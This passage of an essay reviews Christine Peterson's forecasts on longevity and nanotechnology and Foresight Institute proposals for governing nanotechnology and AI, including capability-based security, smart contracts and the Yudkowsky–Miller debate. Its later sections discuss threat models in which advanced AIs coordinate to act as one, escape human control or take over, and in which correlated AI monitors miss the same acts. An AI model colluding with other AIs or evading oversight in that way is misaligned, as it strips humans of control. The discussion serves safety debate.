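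Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* argues that past trends reflect a medical industry that treated the symptoms of old age, and that therapies aimed at its causes should do much better over the coming decades. In an interview in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), Harvard biologist William Mair noted that average life expectancy had risen while maximum lifespan had not. He wanted more work on healthy years, as well as some very ambitious research. Ottsjo, in *Here we go again*, complains that the study by Olshansky and colleagues has no evidence for its title. That is unfair, because 30 years of slowing gains are good evidence about medicine as it has been. They are much weaker evidence about drugs that don't yet exist, but Olshansky and colleagues allow for those. The two sides disagree mainly about whether such drugs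 will arrive in time.

Trials have begun to test some candidate treatments. One is rapamycin, a drug that extends the lives of mice. PEARL, a randomised trial published in 2025, gave healthy older adults a placebo or one of two weekly doses of rapamycin for 48 weeks. The drug had no significant effect on abdominal fat, the trial's main outcome, though women on the higher dose gained lean tissue and reported less pain. These improvements are weak evidence of a benefit, because when researchers look at several outcomes in several groups, one or two will often improve by chance. The trial was also too short to measure lifespan.

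Dogs are also useful for testing longevity drugs because they die sooner than people. TRIAD, the rapamycin trial that Matt Kaeberlein helped to start, was designed to give 580 middle-aged pet dogs either the drug or a placebo for a year and then follow them for two more. Loyal, an American company, has enrolled about 1,300 older dogs in a placebo-controlled trial of a daily pill meant to improve their metabolism. Trials this large could show whether a drug lengthens the lives of ordinary pets. A clear success would support Peterson's forecast more directly than a revived dog would, though dogs and people may respond differently.

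Her forecast still looks reasonable, partly because it is so modest. It extends 22 years beyond the century that Olshansky and colleagues considered, and it covers health as well as length of life.

### Who would get the extra years

A common objection to life extension is that the rich would get it first and perhaps keep it to themselves. The Dutch ethicists Martien Pijnenburg and Carlo Leget made a version of this argument in 2007. They thought it unjust to lengthen the longest lives while people in the poorest countries die decades earlier than people in the richest.

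The British philosopher John Harris has replied that hospitals give some patients kidney transplants even though they can't provide them for all. The American philosopher John K. Davis adds that a ban would take many years of life from the people who could have had the treatment, without giving anyone else more. It might reduce others' distress at being left out, but Davis doubts that this could outweigh such a loss.

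These are strong arguments against a ban, but they don't settle how governments should spend their money. A state that funds research on ageing has less left for preventing deaths from malaria or childbirth, where a small sum can save a young life. Pijnenburg and Leget's objection is strongest as an argument about priorities.

How unequal the result would be depends largely on price. Rapamycin is an old drug that manufacturers can sell cheaply as a generic, whereas storing a body for decades needs equipment, staff and an organisation that lasts. Organ banks might reduce one inequality, since Han and colleagues expect them to help patients who now miss out because a suitable organ becomes available too far away. Longer average lives needn't make ages at death more unequal either. Olshansky and colleagues found that these had become more equal in the populations they studied. But those were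 mostly rich places, and the finding concerns differences within them, so it does little to address Pijnenburg and Leget's concern.

### How far molecular machines have come

The particles that warmed the kidneys are nanomaterials, the first of Peterson's three stages of nanotechnology. The third stage is whole systems of molecular machines. Drexler's route to it began with redesigned proteins, and that step has gone well. David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins that don't exist in nature.

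Designers now do much of this work with AI. One program generates a shape, such as one that would fit against a chosen spot on a virus. A second generates a chain of amino acids that should fold into that shape, and a third predicts how the chain will fold, so designers can discard designs that are unlikely to work before making them. In 2025 Baker's group reported enzymes, designed from scratch, that could carry out a reaction in several steps. Such enzymes are difficult to design because they have to hold their parts in the right positions at every step.

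Such proteins are more like single tools than a factory. They drift through water until they bump into their target, which is the kind of chemistry Smalley accepted, so their success doesn't settle his dispute with Drexler.

In medicine, gene editing is the closest to what Peterson described. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby, KJ Muldoon, who had a rare inherited disease that let ammonia build up in his blood. Tiny fatty particles carried instructions to his liver for making an enzyme designed to correct one of his mutations. Afterwards he could eat more protein and needed less medicine. The treatment repaired an inherited defect after birth, as Peterson had hoped, without using an assembler.

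It was also far simpler than her machines. Doctors had read his DNA in a laboratory beforehand, and the enzyme could make only the change they had built it to make. Peterson's machines would have to do the reading inside the body and repair much more than DNA. A dog that had died might need such repairs throughout its body, including its brain, before anyone could safely restart its heart.

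## How Peterson and co-authors would govern nanotechnology and AI

Peterson has worked for decades on the danger that machines able to repair tissue by rearranging its molecules could also destroy it. She first addressed this danger through rules for nanotechnology and later, with Allison Duettmann and the computer scientist Mark S. Miller, through a plan that also covers AI. The early rules depended heavily on developers acting responsibly, while the later plan is meant to work even if some developers are hostile.

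### Rules for machines that copy themselves

In February 1999 Peterson, Miller and Drexler attended a weekend workshop in Monterey, California, on the safe development of molecular nanotechnology. The guidelines Foresight Institute published afterwards deal mainly with replicators, machines that can copy themselves. Their central rule is that no artificial replicator should be able to reproduce in the natural environment.

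Designers could build that limit into the machine. They might make it depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature, so that an escaped machine would soon stop. They might also broadcast the building instructions from outside, so that copying would end when the signal did. If a machine had to carry its own instructions, its designers would encrypt them so that any copying error scrambled the blueprint. This would prevent evolution, because a replicator with one changed character would produce only useless copies, whereas a bacterium with one changed letter in its DNA usually still works and occasionally works better.

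These are sensible precautions against accidents, and they may not restrict the technology much. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, added that the kind of factory Drexler came to prefer over swarms needs no free-living replicators. It needs only specialised tools that, like a light bulb out of its socket, do nothing outside the factory.

Somebody who wanted to cause harm would leave the safeguards out. The workshop's participants proposed to counter such abuse with criminal penalties and by restricting development tools to people who had accepted the guidelines. They opposed a ban because even one that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it.

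That argument against a ban is weaker than it looks, because a ban that some people broke could still delay development, and people who would ignore a ban would also ignore voluntary guidelines. The group's main precedent was the US rules on genetic engineering from the 1970s, which private laboratories followed voluntarily. But those rules came after biologists had agreed to pause some experiments.

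Letting responsible developers go first makes sense if they use their lead to build defences. In his 2006 version, Jacobstein called for monitoring and an "immune system" of defensive machines, but warned that a skilled attacker might turn such a system against itself. He also accepted that treaties might cover particular weapons, an idea the original group had not endorsed.

### Peterson's testimony to Congress

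On 9 April 2003 Peterson testified before the science committee of the U.S. House of Representatives, which was considering a bill on nanotechnology research. She warned of accidents and sudden job losses, and recommended safety guidelines for the first and retraining for the second. She also feared that companies would patent basic parts such as molecular gears and make the products too expensive for many people. She wanted to discourage such patents and to consider open-source terms for publicly funded research.

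Peterson worried most about deliberate abuse. A government or terrorist group might build ordinary weapons very quickly, watch a whole population with tiny sensors, or make new weapons that she compared to "smart" chemical ones. She proposed an open international research programme with broad cooperation among democracies, and a parallel project on verifying arms control.

Peterson thought a ban would amount to unilateral disarmament, because countries that obeyed it would give up the lead to those that didn't. She also argued that delay itself could be dangerous. In 2003, an attempt at molecular manufacturing would have needed a large project that was easy to monitor. As laboratory tools improved around the world, a smaller team could do the same work and hide it more easily. The safest course might therefore be one fast, well-funded project in a place where every interested party could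 watch it. She cited estimates that it could succeed in 10 to 15 years.

This is a good argument for watching the field early but a weaker one for racing ahead. A successful project would show others that the goal is possible, and an open project's discoveries would also show them how to reach it, which could make a secret project easier.

Other witnesses had different priorities. The chemist Vicki Colvin wanted research money spent on studying the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles already in use, and said most academic researchers saw substantial problems with self-replicating machines. The political theorist Langdon Winner wanted small, bounded trials so that people could reverse any harm. Peterson agreed with Colvin about the money, but asked for a panel of unbiased physicists to judge whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The National Research Council's 2006 report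 came close to such a review, but left the question of feasibility open.

### Replacing insecure software

By 2017 Peterson thought AI would probably arrive before advanced nanotechnology, and she had become especially worried about computer security. In *Christine Peterson on the ’80s futurist movement*, an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, 2017), she said that within two or three years AI would be able to search software for flaws automatically. Attackers could then shut down the computers that supply food, water and electricity. She called this a catastrophic risk, though not one that would end humanity.

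Peterson didn't think patching could make today's operating systems secure. She compared them to a pail full of holes that rusts through in a new place after each repair, and wanted to replace them with systems designed for security from the start. She relayed someone else's proposal for forcing the change: the US National Security Agency would announce that in ten years it would publish every software flaw it knew about. That would give companies a deadline, but it would also endanger anyone who missed it, and Peterson expected many people not to prepare.

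The same year, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann described what the replacement might look like in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. Much of it depends on capability-based security, an idea from the 1960s, in which a program can use only the files and devices it has been specifically given. On many ordinary computers, a game can read most of its owner's documents. In a capability system, it might have access only to its saved scores, so an attacker who took over the game still couldn't read the owner's tax records.

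Their best example of secure software is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Its developers have a computer-checked mathematical proof that its code enforces certain security rules. The proof assumes the hardware behaves as described, and Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that a manufacturer could hide a flaw in a chip.

Peterson and her co-authors thought that getting secure systems adopted would be harder than inventing them. They argued that a security method that reduces performance by even 3 per cent is unlikely to spread widely. They hoped that secure systems could grow alongside the old ones and eventually replace them, as personal computers did with mainframes. They also predicted that after a major attack people would spend even more on the familiar methods that had just failed.

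### Voluntary cooperation

In *Meatspace & Cyberspace*, a 2019 Foresight Institute talk, Peterson considered how to get the best of both physical and digital life. She said that "some people would like to be uploaded", meaning to have their minds run on computers. Others will want to keep their bodies. The two groups would still share a world, since uploads would need electricity and hardware, and people with bodies would depend on computers that uploads might understand much better than they do.

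In *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann, Miller and Peterson offer a general way for such groups to live together without deciding which way of life is best. They want more voluntary interactions, because people normally agree only to what they expect to benefit from. Economists call a change Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. If uploads buy power from a landowner at a price both like, and nobody else suffers, the sale is Pareto-preferred.

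*Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024), a simplified update of the book, presents this as a rule of thumb. The rule has exceptions. The power station might pollute a neighbour's air, and a starving person may freely accept terrible terms. A rule that lets anyone refuse a change also tends to protect whoever owns the most at the start. Voluntary cooperation is therefore a better test of whether an exchange is an improvement than of whether a society is fair.

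The three authors' second principle is to have many centres of power. Peterson and her colleagues consider civilisation already superintelligent because it can solve far more problems than any individual. They think it serves human interests tolerably well because no single goal controls it. They would add AI systems to it as new participants, with different owners and aims, each restraining the others. Their model is the US Constitution, whose designers tried to avoid tyranny rather than build a perfect government.

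The restraint works only if the AIs don't all fail together. Suppose ten AI systems watch for a dangerous act and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2^10, or about 1 in 10 million. If they all miss the same acts, perhaps because their makers trained them in similar ways, the chance is still 20 per cent.

Defence against nanotechnology strains the principle further. Peterson and colleagues imagine a network of automatic monitors that would watch each other as well as everyone else, hide private information unless it met agreed criteria, and physically stop an attack. They admit that this network would effectively monopolise force. It is decentralised in design, but anybody who disliked its rules would have no alternative. They also admit that the first country able to deploy such a system might attack before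 its rivals caught up, and they have no simple answer to that.

### A trade between strangers

Much of the everyday cooperation in this plan would rely on smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically. They usually run on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain.

Suppose Asha wants to sell Ben a digital licence for $1,000. It is worth $800 to her and $1,200 to him, so each would gain $200. They have never met. If Ben pays first, Asha may keep the money and the licence, and if she sends the licence first, he may not pay.

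Asha can deposit the licence in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, and Ben can deposit the money. If both deposits arrive by Friday, the program swaps them. Otherwise, it returns whatever it has received. They don't have to trust each other, because neither can end up with both the licence and the money as long as the program and the blockchain work correctly.

Now suppose Asha is selling a microscope that costs her $800 to supply. The program can't tell whether the parcel contains a working microscope or a brick, so Asha and Ben need an inspector. Let *q* be the chance that the inspector catches a fraud, and let Asha put down a deposit *D* that she loses, along with the payment, if she is caught. She makes $200 by being honest. If sending a brick costs her nothing, cheating earns her on average

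1,000(1 − *q*) − *qD*

If the inspector catches half of all frauds, honesty pays better once the deposit is above $600. If only a fifth are caught, the deposit has to be above $3,000. If Asha has bribed the inspector and *q* is zero, no deposit is large enough. The software can enforce the penalty, but it can't make the inspector honest or detect whether somebody threatened Ben into buying or whether Asha stole the microscope.

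The program itself may also be faulty. In 2016 an attacker took about $60 million from the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum's community then created a new version of the record in which the theft had not happened. This got investors their money back, but Peterson and colleagues call it a terrible precedent because the code was supposed to be final.

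### The debate between Yudkowsky and Miller

In September 2025, Peterson moderated a four-hour debate on superintelligence between Miller and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who has warned about it for more than twenty years. Foresight Institute subtitled the debate "Similar premises, opposite conclusions". Both men think superintelligent AI poses extreme risks, and both want AI to benefit humanity. Yudkowsky expects catastrophe if humans fail to control it. Miller wants to spread power widely and preserve human institutions as AI develops.

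Yudkowsky's main argument against a balance of power among AIs, made in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, is that sufficiently advanced AIs could reason about each other's code and coordinate so closely that they would act as one. Humans couldn't join in, so the AIs' agreements would protect only the AIs. In their joint work, Miller, Peterson and Duettmann reply that systems serving many different owners would have different goals, and would mostly do better by extending the existing rules of cooperation than by overthrowing them. Large companies and states already compete within such rules, but they need human workers, who can refuse orders or leave, and advanced AIs might not need human workers.

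Yudkowsky favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Miller's side can draw on *Gaming the Future* to object that an authority strong enough to enforce such a halt everywhere could itself become a tyranny. Yudkowsky's side can reply that nuclear arms control has limited the spread of weapons without a world government. Peterson's 2003 argument about delay also applies here, because inspectors can find a huge data centre fairly easily, but detection gets harder as developers learn to do the same work with fewer computers.

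The disagreement depends heavily on how quickly AI improves. If progress is gradual, many groups will have comparable systems and can restrain each other, but a system that suddenly pulls far ahead will have no equals to restrain it. In 2017 Miller, Peterson and Duettmann agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the sudden case was more likely and more dangerous. They argued that anyone able to give the first such AI good goals could instead stop it from taking over and spread the technology to others. This avoids settling what humanity ultimately wants, but it still requires reliable control of the AI, which Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to achieve. It also requires the winners of a race to give up their lead.

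### The plan in 2026

Peterson and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the security of a formally secure system doesn't depend on how intelligent the attacker is. This is true if the proof of security is correct and its assumptions hold. The proof for seL4 covers what its code can do, but a blockchain also relies on cryptography. The most widely used kinds of cryptography are safe only if certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. Nobody has proved that they are, so a more intelligent attacker might solve them.

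In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the findings affect Bitcoin or Ethereum. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. If blockchains are affected, the plan can still work as long as their users move to better algorithms. But the findings are a reason for caution about one of the plan's main arguments, that years of attacks on Bitcoin and Ethereum have shown their foundations to be sound, because those years tested them only against the attackers of the time.

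Decentralisation would also slow such a repair, because a blockchain's users have to agree on new rules and asset owners then have to move their assets themselves, while a company can update its own servers. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first and are withholding their methods. For now, everyone else depends on a few organisations to keep a secret, which is the kind of concentrated power the plan was supposed to avoid.

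AI may help more with proofs. The original proof for seL4 took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, which is far too expensive for most software. If AI can write such proofs, they could become much cheaper, and nobody would need to trust the AI, because the proof checker would reject a faulty proof. People would still have to state correctly what a secure program should do, and companies would have to replace their old software.

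### What humans would have to offer

In *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann argues that humans should improve their tools for cooperating with AIs as AIs join in voluntary exchange. Better tools make deals safer, but they don't give anyone a reason to trade with people who have nothing to offer. The 2017 paper addresses that gap by proposing that everyone own some capital. Its three authors expect human skills to lose most or all of their economic value once AI surpasses them, while capital earns extraordinary returns.

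Peterson and her co-authors propose Inheritance Day, an idea Drexler put forward in 1986. On a single day, everybody alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. People could trade some of their share at once, and a trust would release the rest gradually so that they couldn't lose everything through early mistakes. The authors expect the plan to face less opposition than a tax on existing wealth because nobody owns these resources yet. Governments would still have to agree on the division, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim territory in space.

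Ownership would help only if the AIs respected it. They might, since they would want secure property themselves and might fear setting a precedent for taking it. But powerful groups can protect property among themselves and exclude everyone else, as European settlers did when they seized land from the people who already lived there.

Even if the AIs respected human property, people's bargaining power could shrink. Suppose capital earns 30 per cent a year, people spend 5 per cent of their wealth each year, and AIs reinvest everything. After 20 years, human wealth would have grown by a factor of 1.25^20, or about 87, but relative to the AIs' wealth it would have fallen to (1.25/1.30)^20, or about 46 per cent of its starting level. People would also have less and less that the AIs needed.
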